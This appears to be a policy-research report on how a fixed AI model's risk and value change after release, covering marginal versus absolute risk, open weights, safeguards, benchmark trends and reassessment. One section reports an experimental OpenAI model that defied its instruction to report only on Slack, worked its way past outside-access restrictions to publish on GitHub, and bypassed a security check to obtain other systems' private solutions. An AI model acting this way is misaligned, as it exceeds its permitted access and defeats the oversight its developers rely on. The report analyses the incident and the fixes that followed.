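When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used a forecast instead of a fixed margin, projecting time-horizon growth six months ahead on aggressive assumptions. It concluded that further development would pose a low risk of the kinds it was studying if the trend held, but it couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend. The assessment relied partly on what OpenAI told METR about elicitation.

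The main objection to a buffer is that nobody knows how large it should be. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict such gains but warned that their work contained "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work". Past gains have varied widely. METR's improvements to GPT-4 added 8 points, which might have been due to chance, while a higher token limit multiplied AISI's time horizon by seven. A buffer large enough for the biggest gains would restrict many harmless models, but one based on the average gain would be too small when a big gain occurred.

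A gain on one task may also be a poor guide to gains on another. Toolformer's tools helped with arithmetic but not translation, and extra tokens helped with hacking but not medical advice. A single buffer for every danger would therefore be too large for some and too small for others. Developers could set a separate buffer for each danger, using tasks that resemble it, but there is little evidence for doing so. METR acknowledges that its 2024 tasks weren't particularly about dangerous capabilities, where there may be more room for easy improvement.

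These objections are good reasons to doubt any particular estimate, but having no buffer assumes a gain of zero, and the evidence is against that. Better elicitation reduces the buffer a developer needs because testing leaves less to discover, and control over the model reduces it too. Davidson and colleagues argue that a developer can manage with a smaller buffer if it watches how customers use the model and can stop a dangerous enhancement. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests that developers forecast improvements and repeat their tests as elicitation methods advance.

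An open-weight model needs a larger buffer, because its developer can't withdraw it if a later test shows that it is too risky. The buffer would have to cover every capability that anyone might add or discover for as long as copies exist. Redwood Research doubts that a developer can anticipate the efforts of the whole research community.

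## Why a model's risk can rise or fall while its weights stay the same

A newly discovered capability increases a model's absolute risk (the total expected harm), but it may hardly affect the marginal risk (the harm the model adds) if other tools can already do the same thing. The invented figures below, for a harmful task, show how the two risks can move in opposite directions.

| | At release | A year later |
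|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the model | 10% | 20% |
| Success rate with the best alternative | 4% | 19% |
| Difference | 6 points | 1 point |
| Successes in 1,000 attempts with the model | 100 | 200 |
| Successes that the model adds | 60 | 10 |

Absolute risk doubled because people found better ways to use the model, but marginal risk fell from six points to one because the alternative improved faster.

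The table assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If it rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the model would add 100 successes in the later year, up from 60 at release, even though it had lost most of its advantage. To tell how much harm a model adds, we therefore need to know the number of attempts as well as the difference in success rates.

Marginal risk also depends on what counts as the alternative. Suppose people succeed 20 per cent of the time with one company's model, 19 per cent with another company's, and 4 per cent with neither. Withdrawing the better model lowers the success rate by 1 point. Withdrawing only the other one doesn't change the rate, because everyone can still use the better one. Withdrawing both lowers it by 16 points, so the marginal risks of single models don't add up to the risk from all of them.

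Small increases can also add up to a large one without anyone noticing. Five releases that each raise the best success rate by 3 percentage points take it from 4 to 19 per cent. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers regularly review the combined effect of successive releases.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models:

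1. Describe the threat, including who might carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding faults in software. For making fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because open models had already caused clear harm and ran on an ordinary laptop or phone.

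The estimate for software faults depended on conditions in early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models in this way, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. That result is a good reason to repeat the estimate with newer open models, although it doesn't refute the original, because Mythos isn't an open-weight model.

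### The argument that risk rises with age

The argument that an unchanged model becomes more dangerous as it gets older has four premises:

1. The model can do more than its developer's tests found.
2. Methods for bringing out these abilities spread to more people.
3. The model's safeguards weaken, or its developer can't withdraw it.
4. Defences elsewhere in society don't improve fast enough to compensate.

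This is an argument about absolute risk, so marginal risk can fall even if every premise is true.

### Abilities that tests miss

Developers accept that their tests are incomplete. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing the most severe risks, treats the result of any single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because people keep inventing better scaffolding. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors that some abilities may become apparent only after deployment, according to The Indian Express. It also described a model's potential to know that it is being tested as a "significant limitation" on safety assessment. Companies have a legal incentive to list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warnings don't show how often these problems occur.

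Some dangers also appear only under conditions that a laboratory can't easily reproduce. O'Brien and colleagues mention a model that interacts badly with another organisation's systems, and harms that build up slowly, such as job losses in an important industry.

A test can also overstate what criminals will achieve. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, using the highest settings and its best scaffolding. A less skilled person using a model that still refuses may never do as well. METR improved GPT-4's performance only a little by giving it better prompts and tools, but AISI improved performance on hacking tasks a lot by raising the token limit. Tests are therefore more likely to miss abilities that depend on long periods of work.

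### A risk that appeared only in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an experimental model whose dangerous behaviour appeared only when the company's staff began to use it. OpenAI had built the model to work by itself for very long periods, and in May 2026 announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI limited access to the model and monitored how people used it.

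In one exercise, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. It was instructed to report the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the exercise's public rules required entrants to submit their work to GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the public rules. It spent an hour looking for a way past the restrictions on outside access, found one and published its work. Earlier models had given up when they hit the same restrictions.

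OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the technique, and several later record-breaking entries cite it. A dangerous technique would have been just as hard to take back as this harmless one.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security check blocked it, the model bypassed the check and said openly that it was doing so. Each action could look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that judged one action at a time could miss their combined effect.

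OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it until the user has checked what is happening. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, on July 20, 2026, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access.

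This is good evidence that tests can miss a serious risk, because OpenAI had little reason to invent failures of its own. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI gives no figures for the replay and had built the new safeguards in response to the same incidents. The further training also changed the weights, so the model OpenAI brought back was slightly different from the one it had paused.

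### Wider access and better models

A model's ability does no harm until somebody finds a way to use it. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources similar to the original developer's. An ability that only these organisations can use may quickly become available to ordinary users, who need only a finished tool and don't have to understand how it was made.

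Falling costs also widen access. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite the cost of training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Chips had become cheaper for the work they did, and better algorithms needed fewer calculations. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two results:

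- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford to train a model that reaches it.
- The performance effect: a given amount of money buys better performance, so the biggest spenders also advance.

Suppose training a model with a certain dangerous capability costs $800 million, and the cost halves every year. A company that can spend $800 million gets the capability immediately, one with $200 million gets it after two years, and one with $100 million after three. By then, the first company's $800 million buys a model that would have cost $6.4 billion at the start. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first in the leading companies' models and then spread to others, while the leading companies stay ahead.

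This is a conceptual model, and Pilz and colleagues don't use it to measure harm. Its simplest version assumes that every developer's budget stays the same and that all developers benefit equally from new methods. But the leaders have increased their spending faster than others and kept some of their methods secret, which widens the gap. Publishing a leading model's weights narrows the gap, because other people can then use the model without paying to train it.

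Cheaper training gives criminals more substitutes for an existing model without making that model more capable. This reduces the model's marginal risk, even as more people become able to cause harm with one model or another.

However, lack of access to a capable model may not be what holds criminals back. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that information about dangerous diseases was already online, and cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over an internet search. They suggested that the main obstacles to an attack might come after somebody had found the information.

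Those studies tested models from 2023, and developers no longer rely on such results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining protections against models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons.

Hardware is another obstacle to misuse. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise, so the main concern is misuse by well-resourced groups. If chips continue to get cheaper, this protection will weaken even if the models stay the same.

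### Safeguards after release

The safeguards on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, can get stronger after release. When somebody finds a way past them, the developer can improve its filters for every user at once and block the people responsible. Anthropic pays outsiders to report weaknesses and gathers intelligence about attackers. It expects to keep its protections against the simpler chemical and biological threats strong enough, but says it can't guarantee this because attackers keep adapting.

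A developer can also withdraw a hosted model if its safeguards fail, as OpenAI did with its experimental model. This is a strong reason to doubt that risk must rise with age, because misuse that begins on a small scale gives the developer time to react. Withdrawal helps less against a harm so severe that a single success would be a disaster. Developers may also hesitate to withdraw a model, since O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to worry about lost revenue, lawsuits, their reputation and rivals who leave similar models on sale.

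The developer of an open-weight model can only ask websites to stop offering the file, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that people who already have a copy can still pass it on. The developer also can't apply filters or ban accounts, because people can use the model without going through the developer. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which later changes to a copy can weaken. A business can even do this by accident when it adapts a copy for a harmless purpose.

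Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from the training data one of the most durable protections, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. Studies they cite found that this did not make models worse at unrelated tasks. The protection is still incomplete, since a model can use dangerous information that somebody gives it later, and researchers don't yet know exactly which data produce which abilities.

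Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They also recommend releasing some models in stages, so that the developer can still change its mind before publishing the weights, which can't be undone. Z.AI, which helped write their framework, gives its own GLM-5.3 as an example. The company let selected security partners test the model first, then widened access and offered it through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that an open-weight developer can delay publishing the weights, but not that its evaluations found every risk.

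Open weights can also help defenders, who can examine a model, adapt it to their own systems and run it without sending confidential data to another company. They can rely on the model for years because nobody can withdraw it. Whether these benefits outweigh the help to attackers depends on how quickly defenders use the model.

### What lowers risk over time

The expected harm from a model's misuse has three factors:

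expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × harm per success

Any of these can fall while the weights stay the same. The next table shows an invented model that criminals use for email fraud.

| | At release | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month | 1,000 | 1,500 | 600 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Loss per success | $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
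| Expected loss per month | $500,000 | $360,000 | $72,000 |

In the first year, the number of attempts rises by half, but the expected loss falls because companies repair their software and train their staff. In the second year, criminals also start switching to a newer model.

An old model that can exploit a hundred known vulnerabilities becomes less dangerous once most owners have patched them, because a smaller share of its attacks succeed. But programmers keep writing software with new vulnerabilities, and the old model may be able to exploit some of them. Some owners also never install patches, so an attack can keep working on their machines for years after it has stopped working elsewhere.

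**Social adaptation** includes new habits, rules and services. People learn to phone a relative before sending money requested by email, and banks delay unusual payments. Some defences work whatever tool the attacker used. Kapoor and colleagues note that email filters catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Tse and colleagues suggest requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check each order, which would stop some biological attacks at a stage where the attacker needs more than information.

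Fake sexual images show how limited adaptation can be. Kapoor and colleagues think that it is no longer feasible to stop general image models from spreading, but that websites can remove versions made for this abuse and the images themselves. A charity called StopNCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. Removal reduces the harm from each image but doesn't prevent people from making them, and small or encrypted services may not cooperate.

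**Dwindling use** lowers a model's absolute risk because criminals make fewer attempts with it. If they have moved to a newer model, total harm falls only if they do less damage there. Use of a hosted model ends when its developer retires it, but people can keep using an open-weight model for years. Suppose criminals commit 50 frauds a month with a hosted model and 50 with an open-weight one, using the same newly discovered weakness. The hosted model's developer fixes the weakness after two months, so the total for that model is 100. Nobody can fix every copy of the open-weight model, so the frauds continue, falling by half each year as its use declines. They eventually total about 890, half of them in the first year.

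These forces act slowly, but defenders can also gain time from the lead that the best models have over others. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the companies with the best models use them to find and fix software faults that weaker models could later exploit. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, so defenders may have roughly that long. A hospital that needed a year to replace a vulnerable system would still be exposed for five or six months after a free model with the same abilities appeared.

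A better model doesn't always help the defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that even an excellent program for predicting protein shapes may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker program. Defenders can also lose their lead where models are already nearly as good as they can be. They may then have to rely on running more copies than attackers can afford.

Risk is therefore most likely to rise for an open-weight model whose abilities favour attackers, as some biological abilities may. It is much less likely to rise for a hosted model if the developer monitors for misuse and the likely targets can fix their systems quickly. A model's age alone is a poor guide to its risk, because over the same two years people can find a dangerous new way to use one model and develop effective defences against another.

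### Rules that depend on rivals

If a model's marginal risk depends on the alternatives, a developer can argue that its own precautions matter less once a rival has released something similar without them. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has included a clause for this situation. If another leading developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. The clause has four conditions:

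- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must announce the change publicly.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support this claim.

An equally capable rival model with good safeguards wouldn't meet the first condition. In May 2026, OpenAI said this policy was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

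Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now separates the measures it plans to take in any case from more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

Anthropic's policy also contains checks on arguments about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that from other companies' models. The company says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report, which the chief executive and one other official normally approve. If Anthropic has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon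 match it, the company promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

The argument for such clauses is that a developer may achieve little by holding back alone. In the invented example of two companies, withdrawing the better model would lower the success rate only from 20 to 19 per cent, and honest customers would lose a useful product. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

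*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI's clause had already attracted criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

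The main objection is that every developer can cite another developer's model as a reason to keep its own available. In the example, each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its model alone would achieve almost nothing. If both keep their models available for this reason, the success rate stays at 20 per cent, though withdrawing both could reduce it to 4 per cent.

OpenAI's conditions limit this problem but don't remove it. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, but their safeguards let through different shares of harmful requests.

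| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before B's release | 2% | – | 3% |
| After B's release | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| After A and C relax their safeguards | 9% | 10% | 8% |

A and C are still more protective than B, as the clause requires. They can also argue that they have hardly increased the overall risk, because criminals could already use B. If B then improves its safeguards to 2 per cent, A becomes the easiest target. OpenAI's clause has no rule for restoring the earlier level of safeguards when a rival improves. If B's model is open-weight, copies remain available even if B regrets the release, so A and C could use the model to justify their lower safeguards as long as it remains a serious alternative.

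A fixed reference point would make gradual relaxation easier to see. If A had to compare each change with the 2 per cent it started from, nobody could describe an increase to 9 per cent as small. But a fixed reference point wouldn't stop B, and A would still be at a disadvantage if it alone were careful. Anthropic therefore argues that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the leading developers and judged whether each one's case for safety was good enough.

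## Whether these changes are gradual or come in steps

Some of these changes are gradual and others are sudden. The capability of the best available model has risen fairly steadily, apart from a jump in late 2024. A deployed model's performance can decline over years or collapse within days. Its revenue and risk often change abruptly, because they depend on events such as a rival's launch or the publication of a way to bypass its safeguards. The evidence is weakest on how much more people can get out of an unchanged model, because the main studies didn't keep retesting the same model as methods improved.

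### The possible shapes

A quantity declines at a constant rate if it loses the same share of what remains in every period. It then has a half-life, the time it takes to halve:

value = starting value × 0.5^(time ÷ half-life)

A half-life describes a decline only if every halving takes equally long. With a half-life of one year, monthly sales of $80 million fall to $40 million after one year, $20 million after two and $10 million after three. A half-life doesn't fit the hospital models that Xiong and colleagues studied, because their decline slowed. In two years they lost 5.14 per cent of a fresh model's advantage over guessing. With a constant half-life, they would have lost 19 per cent in eight years, but they lost only 12.1 per cent.

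Rising quantities can also follow different paths to the same result. All the invented scores below go from 10 to 70 in four years.

| Shape | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gains | 10 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Diminishing gains (each half the one before) | 10 | 42 | 58 | 66 | 70 |
| A single jump | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| A change of trend | 10 | 15 | 20 | 45 | 70 |

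Someone who ran the test only at the start and in year 4 couldn't tell these shapes apart.

### The frontier: a jump and a faster trend

The record score on the ECI, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 35.5 points in 16 steps between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, according to figures that Epoch AI recalculated in September 2026. Two of those steps, to o1-mini and then to o1, add up to 12.7 points, more than a third of the total. Both models were among the first reasoning models, and OpenAI had trained them to reason at length before answering.

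The number of steps depends partly on how often companies release models, since a company can split one improvement across three launches. Measuring improvement per year avoids this problem.

| Period | Days | Steps | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 464 | 4 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 | 180 | 2 | 12.7 | 26 |
| o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 492 | 10 | 19.0 | 14 |

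The frontier therefore rose slowly, jumped in the second half of 2024, and then rose much faster than before.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* seems to describe a different pattern, a steady trend that became about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The researchers used a change-point test to find when the trend changed. They took the 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and tried 5,000 possible dates, fitting one straight line to the scores before each date and another to the scores after it. The lines fit the scores best when split at April 8, 2024, where the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

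Two lines almost always fit data better than one, so the researchers compared the fits using two scores, AIC and BIC, that add a penalty for each extra parameter. Lower scores are better. The two-line fit had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for a single line, and a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4. When the researchers resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-line fit had the better AIC in 90 per cent of the samples and the better BIC in about 80 per cent. This is good evidence of a change, but its size is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval for the speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

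Both descriptions can be true because the test required the two lines to meet, so a jump would appear as part of a steeper slope. This may also explain why the estimated date is too early. Its 90 per cent interval ends on August 19, 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-mini.

The date may also be too early because of the data. The December 2025 table scores Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 and dates it to May 2024. The September 2026 table separates two versions of that model, scoring the May version at 127.2 and the late September version at 132.7. The older table probably gave the May version a score that Google didn't reach until four months later. This created a rise of 4 points in May 2024 and reduced the later step to o1-mini from 6.6 points to 4.1.

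Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible shapes for the trend in scores. One allows a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The researchers fitted each shape to the models released up to a certain date and used it to predict the next six months of scores. They then added another model and repeated the process. A shape that merely follows quirks in the old data predicts the new scores poorly.

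Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact shape is still uncertain.

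On the fourth measure, based on the machine-learning problems in WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The three measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

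In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimates a trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The two trend lines are about 4.7 points apart in mid-September 2024, or roughly nine months of progress at the slower rate.

Because of this jump, people using a fixed model also fell behind suddenly. OpenAI's August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which scores 129.1, was 1 point behind the frontier until o1-mini appeared. Three months later, when OpenAI released o1, the snapshot was almost 14 points behind.

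The trend may have changed again since. The website Globaia cites a November 2026 assessment in which METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has about doubled. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

### Why small gains can have sudden effects

A steady rise in ability can cause a sudden change in value if a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. The table shows this effect for a 20-step task, assuming mistakes are independent.

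| Chance of getting each step right | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the task | 12% | 36% | 67% | 82% |

A company that needs the task to succeed at least half the time cannot use the model when it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, but can use it at 98 per cent. Someone who measured only single steps would see a gain of 3 percentage points and might not expect new customers.

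Sales jump only if many customers need about the same level of ability. Suppose 100 companies all require a score of 95. Sales go from zero to 100 when the model improves from 94 to 95. If the companies' requirements instead range evenly from 81 to 100, each extra point adds five customers, and sales rise gradually.

A safety rule affects all of a developer's customers at once. Suppose a developer restricts any model that completes 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and new scaffolding raises a model's score from 39 to 41 per cent. The developer limits access the same day. The model has become only slightly more dangerous, but honest customers suddenly lose a feature and criminals find the model harder to misuse. If the test has a margin of error of 3 points, the model could also cross the threshold by chance.

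The evidence behind a decision can cross a threshold as well. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, argue that an organisation should take a decision, such as keeping a model in use, only if its confidence in that decision exceeds a level set in advance. They illustrate how confidence falls when nobody renews the evidence:

confidence = starting confidence × e^(−decay rate × years)

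Suppose confidence starts at 0.95 and decays exponentially at a rate of 0.10 per year, and approval requires at least 0.80. Confidence takes 6.9 years to halve, but it drops below 0.80 after 1.7 years. Approval ends on a particular day, although neither the model nor the evidence changed suddenly.

Srivastava and Sah write in a footnote that real decay is "often non-monotone and frequently discontinuous", meaning that it can reverse and often comes in jumps. They give new competing systems and changes in regulation as examples, but cite no data or studies. They describe their framework as conceptual and untested in practice. Their formula describes decay in confidence in old evidence, which can happen while the model works as well as ever. The paper therefore offers a plausible idea about when to repeat tests, but no evidence that models themselves usually get worse in jumps.

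Real use changed suddenly in June 2026, when 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos could find vulnerabilities by itself. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), however, rose by 3.9 points between early March and early June, close to its usual rate.

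One would expect this if a model had become just good enough for work that many organisations wanted done. However, Mythos isn't among the ECI's record-holders, so the index can't show whether it was a jump in ability. The organisations may also have started searching harder once they heard what Mythos could do.

### Gradual and sudden decline in use

Better evidence of sudden decline comes from Vela and colleagues, who measured how the errors of small predictive models grew with age. They describe three patterns:

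- **Gradual decline.** Errors grow no faster than in a straight line and sometimes shrink again for a while.
- **Explosive decline.** A model works well for some time, and then its errors shoot up.
- **Growing unpredictability.** The errors of different deployments spread further apart as the models age.

The explosive pattern occurred in data that changed only moderately and predictably, so a calm environment doesn't guarantee a slow decline.

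The typical error across copies of a model can stay the same while the errors become less predictable. Suppose ten copies all have a relative error of 1.0 when new. Three years later, eight still have an error of 1.0, but two have an error of 5.0. The median is still 1.0, although the mean has risen to 1.8. A hospital using one of the two worse copies needs to know that copy's error, which neither the median nor the mean shows.

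Averages can also make sudden failures look gradual. Suppose a company deploys one model at the start of each month from January to December, and a change in the law makes all twelve fail on December 31. The December model fails at an age of one month, the November model at two months, and so on. A graph of average error by age would rise steadily over a year, even though each model failed in a single day. This matters less for Vela and colleagues, who chose data without sudden jumps, but it could mislead a company that combines records from many customers. Plotting errors by calendar date as well as by age would show that the models failed at the same time, which suggests a common cause.

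For hosted language models, the best-documented declines were sudden and reversible. The faults at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 began with specific changes to its software or servers and ended when engineers fixed them. A half-life would describe these cases badly, because quality returned to normal after each repair. But gradual declines may be missing from public records because they are harder to notice.

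### Successive improvements to one model

When a user adds a tool or a better prompt to a fixed model, the improvement usually comes all at once. It is less clear whether later improvements tend to be smaller than earlier ones.

AISI's hacking tests come closest to showing whether improvement is gradual or comes in steps, though only for improvement from more computation per attempt. Each doubling of the token limit added about as many points as the one before but took twice as many extra tokens. Because customers pay per token, each further gain of the same size costs them about twice as much as the last.

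Other tests suggest large jumps are still possible after release. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, but METR's combined improvements to GPT-4 had no clear effect. These results came from different models and tasks, so they can't show whether gains shrink over time. None of these studies retested one model snapshot every few months with the best methods then available.

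Such a study would also have to account for the order in which improvements are made. Suppose a tool alone adds 10 points, a better prompt alone adds 8, and the two together add 12 because they prevent some of the same mistakes. The prompt would then add 8 points if it were introduced first, but only 2 if it were introduced after the tool.

| Order | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, then prompt | 10 | 2 |
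| Prompt, then tool | 8 | 4 |

Gains seem to diminish in both rows, but only because the improvements overlap. Researchers would need to test the improvements both separately and together.

A test with a maximum score creates a similar problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, so further improvement could add at most 0.1 points. This limit does not indicate how much people could still improve Astra's work on harder tasks.

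### Why revenue and risk often move in steps

Zhang and Zhang treat a fixed model's loss of value as continuous because they assume that the frontier advances at a constant rate. In practice, companies launch models on particular days. Under Zhang and Zhang's market-share formula, if three of four equal companies improve their models by 10 per cent on three different dates, the fourth company's share falls in three steps, from 25 per cent to 23.4, then 22.0, then 20.8.

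These steps are less abrupt when customers switch at different times. Some switch on launch day, while others wait for a contract to end or for their engineers to test the new model. Revenue therefore tends to fall faster after a launch and more slowly between launches. A price cut, such as the one for GPT-5.6 Luna, lowers revenue per token immediately. Use of a hosted model ends on its retirement date, so a half-life cannot describe that final drop.

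The available usage records are often too coarse to show such steps. Trišović counted papers once a year and fitted a smooth curve, so a sudden fall would have looked gradual in her results. Daily billing records could show the difference, but developers rarely publish them.

The same event can change a model's marginal risk suddenly and its absolute risk gradually. When an equally capable free model appears, an older model's marginal risk can fall in a day, but its absolute risk falls only if criminals switch to the new model, which takes time.

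### How to tell the shapes apart

A jump is convincing only if it is larger than the measurement error. Of the 16 steps in the ECI record, only two, o1-mini and o1, have 90 per cent intervals that don't overlap with the previous leader's. The other 14 steps may also be real, since overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, but their sizes are uncertain.

A company that monitors its own model faces the same problem. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks one month and 55 of 100 different tasks the next. The standard error of each result is about 5 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. With 1,600 tasks a month, the standard error is about 1.2 points, and a fall from 60 to 55 per cent would be strong evidence of a change. Using the same tasks each month also helps, because a fall can't then be due to harder tasks.

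Telling a gradual change from a sudden one depends on the number of test dates as well as the number of tasks. Two large tests a year apart can show that performance fell but not whether it fell gradually. With several results before and after a suspected change, developers can compare whether a jump or a new trend fits better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, looks for only one change point and notes that real accelerations might be more continuous and would need other methods.

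Changes to the test can create or remove steps. In July 2026, Epoch AI said that seven of its newly added benchmarks would count towards the ECI. In Epoch AI's June figures, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and narrowly missed the record. In the September figures it scores 162.5, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, so the record now has a new step in June 2026. To study the shape of a change, a researcher should recalculate all the scores with one set of tests instead of combining figures from different editions.

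Whether progress looks gradual also depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles every four months forms a straight line on a graph where each step up is a doubling, but curves steeply upwards on an ordinary graph. *General capability*, a forum post on how to measure ability, argues that the spacing of ECI points depends on modelling assumptions, much as going from an IQ of 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase as going from 115 to 130. A different scale could make the jump to reasoning models look larger or smaller. Measures with a direct meaning, such as completed tasks or dollars lost to fraud, avoid some of this difficulty.

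A log of known changes makes all of these tests more reliable. If a company knows that an engineer changed the model's memory on a certain day, it can compare the results just before and after that day, and a sudden fall is much harder to dismiss as chance. A company that instead searches two years of results for the most suspicious date will probably find one even if nothing happened.

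## How developers reassess models already in use

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers of the most capable models repeat a light version of their risk assessment about every three months after release. They also wanted developers to repeat the assessment and update the safeguards whenever someone made a significant discovery about a released model's capabilities.

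Developers can reassess a model after a fixed time, after a measured change in the model or its enhancements, or after an incident, though each of these triggers misses something. Similarly, many countries require car inspections every year or two, a careful owner has the brakes checked after fitting a more powerful engine, and an insurer examines a car after a crash.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
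|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A company tests its chatbot every six months | A way past the filters that somebody posts the day after a test |
| A measured change | A company tests its chatbot again after giving it web access | Improvements that users make by themselves, and changes in the world around the model |
| An incident | A company investigates after its chatbot helps with a fraud | Harm that nobody notices or connects with the model |

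An incident also comes too late as a trigger if the first one is a disaster.

Developers who review a model more often find problems sooner, though they may miss more if they hurry each review. If problems start at random times and developers find each one at the next review, a problem goes undiscovered for an average of three months with reviews every six months, and about six weeks with reviews every three months.

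In 2023, Anthropic set a three-month interval between rounds of tests. A year later, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), it finished a round three days late, said the extra time had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had made its teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as picking the best of several attempts. Rushed work would explain those omissions, although Anthropic also had an obvious motive to call the deadline too strict because it had just missed it.

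### What the companies' policies require

Anthropic's policy now covers older models in the most detail. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the risks on a "coverage date" that Anthropic chooses, at most 30 days before publication, and includes every model publicly available on that date. It also includes internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each model, Anthropic must give test results, describe the safeguards and analyse the absolute risk that remains. It must also disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those in the previous report.

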